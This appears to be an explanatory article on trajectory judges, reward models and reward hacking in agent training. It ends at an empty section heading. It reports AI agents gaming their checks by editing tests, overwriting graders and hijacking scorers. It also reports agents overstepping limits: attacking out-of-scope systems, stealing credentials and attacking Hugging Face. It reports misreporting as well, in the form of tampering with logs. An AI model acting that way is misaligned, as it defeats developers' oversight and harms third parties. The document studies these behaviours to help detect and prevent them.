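# Judge models that critique what AI agents do, and whether they reduce reward hacking

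## What is a trajectory judge, and how does it differ from a reward model?

A trajectory judge is a language model that reads the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and assesses it, often by writing a critique that describes in plain language what went wrong or right. Developers usually train agents on just one number per attempt, such as a 1 if the software tests passed and a 0 if they failed. Some researchers propose adding critiques to that number or replacing it with them. A reward model, which is an older approach, is also a neural network that assesses another model's output, but it normally returns a score without an explanation.

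Trajectory judges and reward models overlap. Some developers call a system that writes critiques a reward model, and some training setups reduce an elaborate judge's output to a single number per attempt.

### Agents, trajectories and rewards

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and seeing their results before it chooses the next step. In τ-bench, a common test, the agent handles customer support for a simulated shop or airline. It talks with a simulated customer, looks up and changes orders through software tools, and has to follow the company's rules. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of critiques that human experts have rated, defines it as the ordered list of the user's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tools' outputs. *Reinforcement Learning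 in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 steps for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Counsel* cites a figure of about two hours for a person to annotate one trajectory from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, which is a large part of why people want to automate the work.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action. The policy attempts a task, an evaluator assigns the attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make actions more probable if high rewards followed them and less probable if low rewards did. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) simplifies this update to the change in the model that would make an action more likely,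 multiplied by a number for how good the action was. His simplest example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and after many rounds it learns to heat the room only when it is cold.

Hu and colleagues describe the standard reward for an agent as 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with nothing for the steps along the way. This is a scalar reward, meaning one number for the whole trajectory, and an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final result. A process reward scores individual steps instead.

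Most of the systems discussed below do not feed the raw reward into the update. They first convert it into an advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt did than other attempts at the same task. The most popular recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train the Chinese company's reasoning model R1, sampling 16 answers to each question. (R1's training covered mathematics, code, logic and general chat, not long tool-using tasks.) Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, apply the same formula to agents that search the web and run code:

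Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and R is the set of rewards for the whole group. The formula subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose an agent tries one task eight times, passing twice and failing six times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then pushes the policy towards what it did in the two passes and away from what it did in the six failures, with each failure having a third as much weight as each pass. If all eight attempts had failed, every reward would equal the average and the group would not change the policy.

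With an outcome reward, this formula gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage, as *RELACE* (2026), a method for dividing credit among an agent's actions, points out. A clever database lookup at step 3 is therefore rewarded or penalized as much as a blunder at step 40. The reward Rᵢ can come from a program, a reward model or a judge, but it must be a number, so a written critique can't serve as Rᵢ directly.

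### Four ways to evaluate an attempt

The simplest evaluator is an ordinary program. At the end of a τ-bench conversation, a script compares the shop's database with the expected state and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. To train R1, DeepSeek-AI compared final answers to math problems with the known answers and ran code against test cases. Researchers call such rewards verifiable. These programs check only the outcome, and someone has to specify in advance what counts as a good one.

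For requests where nobody can do that, developers use reward models. Typically, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. DeepSeek-AI trained its reward model for helpfulness in general chat on 66,000 such pairs, with an earlier DeepSeek model picking the better answers. The reward model has R1's architecture plus a "reward head", an extra output that produces a single preference score. For mathematics and code, the company avoided neural reward models, arguing that large-scale training with them leads to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

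A judge is a language model that assesses by generating text. In the simplest case, the text is a verdict. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies a judge of this kind, which reads an agent's trajectory and predicts whether the agent succeeded, without access to the true outcome. To reduce over-crediting, which means passing runs that failed, the method improves the rubric, the written list of criteria the judge applies, and leaves the judge model unchanged.

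A trajectory judge can also return a critique. Fan and colleagues' Agent-RRM produces reasoning about the agent's run, a critique of specific flaws, and a score between 0 and 1. Other judges produce a critique without a score. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes critique-based models as generating textual feedback rather than scalar scores.

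| Evaluator | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The final answer, the test results or the end state of a database | Pass or fail, sometimes a number |
| Reward model | Usually the request and the final answer; some versions read the reasoning, or each step | A number |
| Language-model judge with a verdict | One answer, a pair of answers, or a trajectory | A category, such as success or failure |
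| Trajectory judge with a critique | The trajectory | Prose, with or without a score |

The table's middle column is simplified. Some reward models evaluate the process as well as the result, so evaluating the process isn't what distinguishes judges from reward models. DeepSeek-AI's helpfulness model considers only the final summary that a user would see, but its safety model evaluates the whole response, including the reasoning, and still provides only a reward value for training. Process reward models, which score a chain of reasoning step by step, have existed for years.

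The terms are used inconsistently, partly because "reward model" refers to the job of producing the signal used in training, while "judge" refers to one way of doing that job. The survey just mentioned classifies judges that write critiques as a subtype of "generative" reward models. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, suggested using "generative reward modeling" when the judgments feed into training and "LLM-as-a-judge" for the technique in general, but not everyone has followed this convention. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics have been developing the same methods under different terminology. By his count, under 10 percent of the works they cite come from the other field.

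A judge that explains its verdicts is not necessarily more accurate than one that only gives scores. *RewardBench* found that the best conventional reward models beat the best generative ones, and the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book says generative ones still tend to trail on tests of reward models. The *RewardBench* comparison is old and used pairs of answers, not agents' trajectories, so it is weak evidence about trajectory judges.

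### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for trajectory judges tend to combine three claims: the judge evaluates the process as well as the result, covers several dimensions instead of one, and gives feedback in words as well as numbers. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Judges that read the entire trajectory can return different amounts of information. The success-or-failure judge described above returns one bit. *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training agents that look things up, provides much more. It gives a fixed language model the whole trajectory and the correct answer, and the model labels each action Good or Bad. These labels become rewards for individual turns, but the agent never sees any written criticism.

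Judges that read the process differ in how much information they have. Pisupati and colleagues had their judges assess each step separately, using only what the agent had seen up to then, so strictly speaking they judged steps rather than whole trajectories. A judge that works this way can flag a problem while the agent is still running. The *CriticSearch* critic works with hindsight, so it can mark down a search that looked sensible at the time but turned up nothing useful. It can only do this afterwards, and only when the correct answer is known.

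Scoring several dimensions doesn't require a trajectory. Gehrmann describes a popular line of work on reward models that score rubrics instead of giving one generic preference, and such a model can rate a finished answer for accuracy, tone and completeness without information about how it was produced. Separate scores can also be combined before they are used for training. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains coding agents with a model that reads the completed run, from locating the fault to validating the fix, and rates it between 0 and 1 on each criterion of a rubric. The ratings are then combined into a weighted sum. With two equally weighted criteria, a run that gets 0.9 for finding the fault and 0.3 for checking the repair scores 0.6, and so does a run with the two ratings swapped. The training algorithm receives only the sum, so it can't distinguish the two runs even though the judge rated them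 differently.

*Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works the same way. It calls a judge separately for each criterion, chiefly task completion but also others such as following a style guide or using a particular tool. The reward is again a weighted sum, given at the end of the run. The judge can also give written reasons for its scores. *SeekJudge* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer, condenses a run into a text timeline and then goes back to individual screenshots for missing evidence. When the judge is used in live training, its detailed labels also become one reward per attempt.

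The oldest and most familiar case is a judge that explains its verdict in words but doesn't consider how the answers were produced. One example is the judge in MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, whose instructions Lambert reproduces. The judge receives a user's question and the final answers of two assistants, writes a short explanation comparing them, and then names a winner or declares a tie. Its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, but it gives only one overall verdict.

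Some systems combine all three properties. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge reads a model's reasoning, scores it on five dimensions (for code, these include the quality of the plan and the coherence of the steps), and adds a total score and a short rationale. However, it evaluates reasoning about math and code problems, not the work of a tool-using agent. Agent-RRM does judge tool-using agents, and it reads the process and gives written feedback, but it gives one overall score rather than one per dimension.

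Keeping the claims separate matters most when interpreting experiments. A team that replaces a pass-or-fail test with a trajectory judge that writes critiques changes what the evaluator reads, how finely it grades and what form its output takes, all at once. If the agent improves, the critiques may be the cause, or the gain may come entirely from the finer-grained score, which a reward model could have supplied without an explanation.

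### Where the idea came from

Models that write critiques predate the current interest in agents, and the first ones wrote for people. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries, to help human evaluators notice flaws they would otherwise miss. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, introduced CriticGPT, which critiqued ChatGPT's code for human reviewers. The same year, Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues introduced Agent-as-a-Judge, which uses an agent to evaluate other agents. Pisupati and colleagues list it among the projects that compared a judge's final judgments with human ones but didn't measure the quality of its critiques. After R1, many reasoning reward models appeared in 2025, which work through an assessment in text before they assign a reward. One of them, RM-R1, first derives a rubric and then evaluates the candidate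 answers against it. Fan and colleagues found that little of this work dealt with agents. They single out two agent systems from 2025, Atom-Searcher and PPR, which scored individual steps and gave the agent only numbers. They built Agent-RRM to fill this gap.

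## Why does a single number invite reward hacking?

Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts to fix the same bug, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the test suite passes and 0 if it fails.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed the bug | 1 | +1 |
| B | Left the bug in place and edited the tests so that they pass | 1 | +1 |
| C | Fixed the cause but missed one edge case, so a test still fails | 0 | −1 |
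| D | Found nothing | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which is how the GRPO formula arrives at +1 and −1. Training reinforces the cheat exactly as much as the honest fix. (It also discourages C as much as D, although C did most of the work.)

Even when a cheat and an honest fix earn the same reward, training favors cheating in the long run. The agent can edit the tests for every bug, but it has to find each honest fix anew. Suppose the agent cheats in half of its attempts and always succeeds, and works honestly in the other half and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The average reward is then 0.65. Over many attempts, cheating has an average normalized advantage of about +0.73 and honest work about −0.73, so honest work becomes less likely.

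Real models learn to do what B does. In *Steering RL training*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems and left a loophole that let the model overwrite run_tests(), the function that evaluated its answers. They never prompted or explicitly trained it to cheat. It learned to cheat in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards cheated 79 percent of the time in the evaluation environment. LeetCode problems are short exercises, so this setting is simpler than an agent working in a large codebase.

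Researchers call a measure like the test result a proxy, because it stands in for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. The theory of reward hacking is mostly about when a proxy is safe to train on.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, the proxy and the true reward, over a set of policies that the agent might follow. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

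J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Ties don't count as hacking under this definition. The tests give A and B the same score, so those two attempts alone wouldn't make the tests a hackable proxy. B and C would, because B gets the higher score even though most developers would prefer C's partial fix to B's untouched bug and doctored test suite.

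Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another set that is worth more to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the second result twice as much.

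Ignoring fine distinctions can also be safe or unsafe. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth less (2.5 against 3). The owner would have to know the true values quite precisely to tell which case applies.

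The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but language models choose their actions by probability. For policies of that kind, Skalse and colleagues proved a much more restrictive result. On the set of all policies that give every action a positive probability, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value and so provides no training signal.

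In the bug example, a policy that always does B scores 1 on the tests, while one that does A nine times out of ten and D the rest of the time scores 0.9. The user is far better off with the second policy, which fixes nine bugs in ten instead of none. When an agent can mix behaviors in any proportion, a tie between a good attempt and a bad one always means that some worse policy will outscore a better one, unless the proxy rates everything the same.

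For a finite set of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact condition for this guarantee. We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The guarantee fails if all the points lie on one line, because then a reward can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or make them all equal.

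Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to hacking. For example, a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but a dishwashing robot won't find that policy. The proof also assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The researchers still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers have to restrict the available policies, limit the optimization, or use methods that don't optimize a reward.

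The theorem doesn't depend on where the proxy comes from. A trajectory judge's score is a proxy as well.

### What happens as optimization continues

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a proxy could fail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this failure develops. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score during optimization.

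They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. The gold score R then followed these curves:

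Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much true improvement early optimization brings, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, with separate values for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the decline after it is more gradual. In both cases, the proxy score keeps rising past the peak.

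Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve afterwards. Larger proxies trained on more data could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers also tried a common precaution, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. In their setup, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

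The fall in the true score suggests that the proxy's error was more than random noise. The model may, for example, have found answers that the proxy systematically overrates. If the proxy were just the true score plus well-behaved random noise, pushing the proxy up would still push the true score up, only more slowly.

All of this is history in one sense. The models belonged to the GPT-3 series and wrote single replies to prompts, so the numbers don't carry over to current agents. But the question has stayed alive, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion (again on single answers). They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

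√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Extra optimization is therefore useless or harmful once K exceeds log M, and more data raises that ceiling very slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter.

### How often current agents cheat

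Gray Swan, an AI security company, published one of the broadest comparisons in December 2026, a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives a cheating rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own announcement (2026) differs slightly, putting the lowest rates, all from OpenAI and Anthropic models, between 0.7 and 9.5 percent.

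These rates depend on how tempting the scenarios are, so they don't show how often the same models cheat in ordinary use. Scalar rewards are standard across the industry, and all these models were probably trained on them. If so, something other than the use of a single number accounts for most of the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. Better-designed training tasks are an obvious possible explanation, but the results can't confirm it.

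Anthropic has tested the opposite case, in which the training tasks are bad. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible picture of how a real training run might look if Anthropic hadn't worked to prevent and detect hacking.

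The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and went much further in later tests. In one simulated security test, it was told that it had real internet access and that targets outside the test were out of scope. It described outside infrastructure as real, then attacked it anyway. In other tests it stole credentials, tried to hijack the grader, and gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. This before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of hackable tasks from that of a lot of extra training.

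Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader and offered no high reward for misbehaving, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research in such tests. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. OpenAI calls this kind of pattern "reward-seeking", in which a model has some representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

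Other experiments disagree about how far the damage spreads. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a range of hackable coding tasks. The models also cheated on quite different tasks, but they didn't show the severe misbehavior. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, found broader effects, including sabotage of safety research. What those models learned from the reward evidently also depended on the instructions given during training, since models told that cheating was allowed became far less misaligned than models strictly warned against it.

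In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym organized an attack over several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident showed agents pursuing a score outside a planned experiment. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to find out what had happened. According to a summary Greenblatt (2026) published the next day, the agents had a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

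noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR's reconstruction suggests the agents attacked because they wanted to understand how the scorer was implemented. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack. This was an evaluation, so it shows what the agents were already disposed to do when faced with a score, but not what any particular reward taught them.

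Weak scorers are easy to find. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit benchmarks. It scored 100 percent on six of eight benchmarks, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld, without solving a single task.

### Is the number at fault, or what it measures?

None of this evidence shows that using a single number causes reward hacking. In the bug example, the developer could run the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit. B would then fail, and the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0. The advantages would be about +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others, so training would discourage the cheat even though the reward is still a single number.

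Theory also supports this objection. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, two rewards that rank all policies identically are unhackable, so a correct scalar would be safe to optimize. They also cite a 2018 result by Jan Leike and colleagues that any desired behavior is, in principle, optimal under some reward function. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold standard was itself a scalar, and the harm came from the gap between it and the scalar being optimized.

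On this view, the remedy is better measurement, and much official and industry advice amounts to that. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehavior. But it also says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

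Keeping a few tests hidden from the agent can do little to help catch cheats like B. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks where agents could easily hardcode the expected answers or edit the test files. Hidden tests added very little, while a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. This result favors judges as detectors, although the cheats were fairly recognizable and the agents weren't training against the judge, which might have taught them to fool it.

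### What a weighted sum cannot express

Some researchers had already argued that no scalar reward could be good enough, however carefully someone designed it. In 2021, *Reward is enough*, by David Silver and colleagues, proposed that maximizing a reward is sufficient to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, from perception to language. A robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean would have to learn to recognize utensils and predict what people will do with them. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should have a separate reward for each objective, and that a single scalar carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behavior.

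Their most concrete argument is mathematical: some sensible compromises can never win under a weighted sum. Take two goals, speed and safety, and three ways of doing a job:

| Approach | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the weights add up to 1, Z always scores 0.4. One of the weights must be at least 0.5, so either X or Y always scores at least 0.5. No choice of weights makes Z score highest, even though it is the only approach that someone who needs a bit of both could accept.

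Systems that add up rubric scores do have this limitation, but it comes from the addition rather than from using a single number. A developer could instead use the lower of the two scores as the reward, which is still one number and gives X and Y a 0 and Z a 0.4. Similarly, when there is a rule the agent must never break, enough speed can offset a violation in a weighted sum, but not if the reward drops to 0 after any violation.

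Scoring one attempt at a time can't capture every preference. Suppose a company wants its purchasing agent to split orders evenly between two equally good suppliers. The even split earns the average of the two suppliers' rewards, which can't be higher than both. So no reward per order can make the even split strictly better than always choosing one supplier. Skalse and colleagues cite a related 2021 result by David Abel and colleagues, which shows that rewards depending only on the current situation and action can't express every ranking of policies or trajectories.

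I don't think any of this does much to support written critiques, though. Vamplew and colleagues argue for using several numbers, and a judge that writes a critique of one trajectory can't see the purchasing agent's overall pattern either.

### What a number hides

A single number doesn't include the reason it was given, so a mistake in it is hard to notice and fix. This is a stronger objection than the claim that a scalar can't represent the right goal, which is mostly wrong, or at least irrelevant.

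As attempt B spreads through training, the developer sees the share of passing runs go up, which also happens when the agent gets better at fixing bugs. Gao and colleagues could see the gold score fall because they had built a gold model, but someone training a real agent usually has only the proxy score. To discover that the agent is editing tests, a person or program has to examine what it did, so Qi and colleagues recommend monitoring training transcripts and attacking one's own environments to find their weaknesses.

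Knowing the reason for a low score also helps the developer fix the problem. If a second evaluator gives B a 0.2, the developer learns only that two scores disagree. If it reports that the agent changed a test file at step 12, the developer can open the trajectory, check whether that is true, and protect the file in every future run. A wrong critique is also easier to catch than a wrong score, because someone can check its claims.

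Programs can supply some of this. A test runner lists which tests failed, and a simple script can flag changes to test files. But somebody has to think of each check beforehand, whereas a reader of the trajectory might notice a cheat that nobody anticipated. The reader needs an accurate record, though, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed.

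This argument is narrower than the one people often make for critiques. It supports having a judge read trajectories and explain what it finds, which developers could do while still training on a number. If they reduce the critique to a score before the update, only people who read the critiques learn more about B, because the training algorithm receives no more information about it than before.

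## Why does an outcome reward miss partial progress?

A pass-or-fail reward can train an agent poorly even when the agent doesn't cheat. In the bug example, the nearly complete fix received a reward of 0, the same as finding nothing. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines as determining which actions are responsible for the rewards. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so training discourages good steps in failed attempts and reinforces wasted steps in successful ones.

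### Supervision through a straw

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, criticized outcome rewards in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his example, a model tries a math problem a hundred times and gets the correct answer three times. Training then makes every token (word or word fragment) of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work produces a single number, which training then applies to the whole attempt. A person would review which parts went well and which didn't. Agents' attempts are often much longer than a math solution, so each number covers more decisions.

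Patel described the result as "one final bit". A bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and a pass-or-fail result carries at most that much. It carries a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. For an agent that passes with probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 5 percent, that is about 0.29 bits per attempt, whether the attempt took 5 steps or 200.

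Karpathy also called the signal noisy, and noise averages out over many attempts. Suppose an agent reads the error log first in half of its attempts and passes 50 percent of those, but only 30 percent of the others. The overall pass rate is 40 percent, so GRPO gives each pass about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. Attempts that start with the log average +0.20 and the others average −0.20, so training favors reading the log. But the gap in pass rates takes about 90 attempts to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck, and a long attempt can contain dozens of such choices. A harmless detour averages zero, so a pass-or-fail reward doesn't discourage it.

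Karpathy said that no current language model did anything like a person's review, though he had seen papers attempting it. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covered 69 papers on credit assignment for language models as of April 2026, 40 of them on agents or mixed settings. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, proposes looking back at a successful attempt to estimate how necessary each action was.

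### When every attempt fails

If every attempt in a group fails at a task, averaging doesn't help, because the group doesn't change the policy at all. As part of *TEV*, a project on training agents for long tasks, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculated how often this happens. If an agent passes with probability p and makes G attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, all of them fail in 66 percent of groups at a pass rate of 5 percent, and in 92 percent at a pass rate of 1 percent. Making 32 attempts would reduce the 66 percent to 19 percent, but would take four times as much compute.

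A judge that scores progress can rank the failures. Here are three ways of scoring four failed attempts:

| Scoring | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Judge, clear differences | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | +1.53, +0.22, −0.65, −1.09 |
| Judge, almost no differences | 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

Training can reinforce the attempt that got furthest when the judge's scores differ clearly. If the scores are almost the same, a gap of 0.01 could easily be noise, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it nearly as large as a real difference. Training then strongly reinforces one attempt and strongly discourages another without good reason.

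Giving the judge's score a small weight doesn't fix this. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing plus a quarter of the progress score. When one attempt passes, the pass affects the advantages much more than the progress scores do. When all of them fail, the weight shrinks the scores and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels out and the advantages are the same as in the table. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would help, as would adding a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. With the table's scores and a constant of 0.05, the meaningless advantages of ±1.41 shrink to about ±0.18, while the best attempt in the group with clear differences still gets about +1.25.

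Hu and colleagues avoid judge noise by measuring progress with a program. They start from a complete and correct hidden solution, such as a clean retail database, damage it in known ways, and have the agent repair it. Since they know the correct state after every stage, a program can score the agent's files from 0 to 1 after each turn. The reward is 1 for passing plus 0.25 times the final progress score. In one group of eight attempts, five ran out of room in the model's context, two submitted an incomplete database, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. Pass-or-fail scoring gave all eight a 0, but their progress scores differed.

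After training, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 28 percent of the tasks in the computing and math part of Agents' Last Exam at least once in five tries, 65 percent more than before. That gain comes from 1,170 new training tasks as well as the new reward, so we can't tell how much partial credit contributed. The method also requires tasks with known intermediate states. Most real work doesn't have these, which is the main reason to consider a judge instead.

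### Scoring individual steps

A progress score for a whole attempt still applies one number to every step. Process rewards score each step separately, but it isn't obvious what makes a step good. In mathematics, a line of reasoning is usually right or wrong. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's actions aren't so clearly correct or incorrect. An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back. An agent that wants to post a comment on a page may appear to be moving away from its goal when it leaves to log in, even though it can't post without doing so.

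Researchers therefore tend to define a step's value as the chance of success after it. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance by building a tree of possible attempts at each task. They repeatedly picked a promising point in the tree, had the agent propose up to five next actions, and played each one out to the end. They labelled each point with the average result of the continuations tried from it. If two of five continuations succeeded and the others earned nothing, the label would be 0.4. They then trained a reward model to predict these labels, so that it could score new attempts without a search.

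Xia and colleagues trained the reward model on three tasks and tested it on nine, including web shopping, household chores in a text world, and tool use. With an 8-billion-parameter agent, they used it to pick the best of five attempts, which raised the average score from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5, a gain of 8.8 points. They didn't use the scores to train the agent, though. The gain is good evidence that the scores contain real information, but it doesn't tell us whether they would remain reliable if an agent were learning to raise them. When the researchers asked an untrained 8-billion-parameter language model to pick the best attempt instead, the average was 52.1, slightly worse than having no judge. (That was a small model by current standards.)

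Tree search requires many extra attempts and an environment that can return to an earlier point, which a live website may not allow. Xi and colleagues instead used 16 ordinary attempts per task. After each step, their model predicts the chance that the agent will eventually succeed, which they call "promise". "Progress" is the change in this prediction from one step to the next. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the step's progress is 0.2.

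The label for the last step is the true outcome. The label for each earlier step is the model's own prediction for the step before, adjusted by the changes in its later predictions, with the nearest changes given the most weight. Repeating this as the model improves gradually spreads information about the outcome back to the early steps. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, a standard technique that corrects earlier predictions with later ones.

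Another way to score steps is to start fresh attempts from each one and count the step as good if any attempt succeeds. This used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM's method on a web-shopping task and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow written instructions, and it produced slightly worse models. With a 3-billion-parameter agent on the shopping task, a search guided by AgentPRM succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when guided by a model that predicts only the final outcome. In a small reinforcement learning experiment on BabyAI and a crafting game, agents also improved more steadily with AgentPRM than with other reward models. All these tasks allowed at most 20 rounds of interaction, so the results are weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

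(A different project from 2025, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, is also called AgentPRM. It reports that small models trained with process rewards beat GPT-4o on household tasks in a text world, and it lists the shaping of process rewards as a remaining challenge.)

AgentRM and both AgentPRMs return only numbers. *TRCA* (2026) is closer to a judge model. It scores each step against a rubric and uses these scores as the main training signal.

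### Collecting credit without finishing

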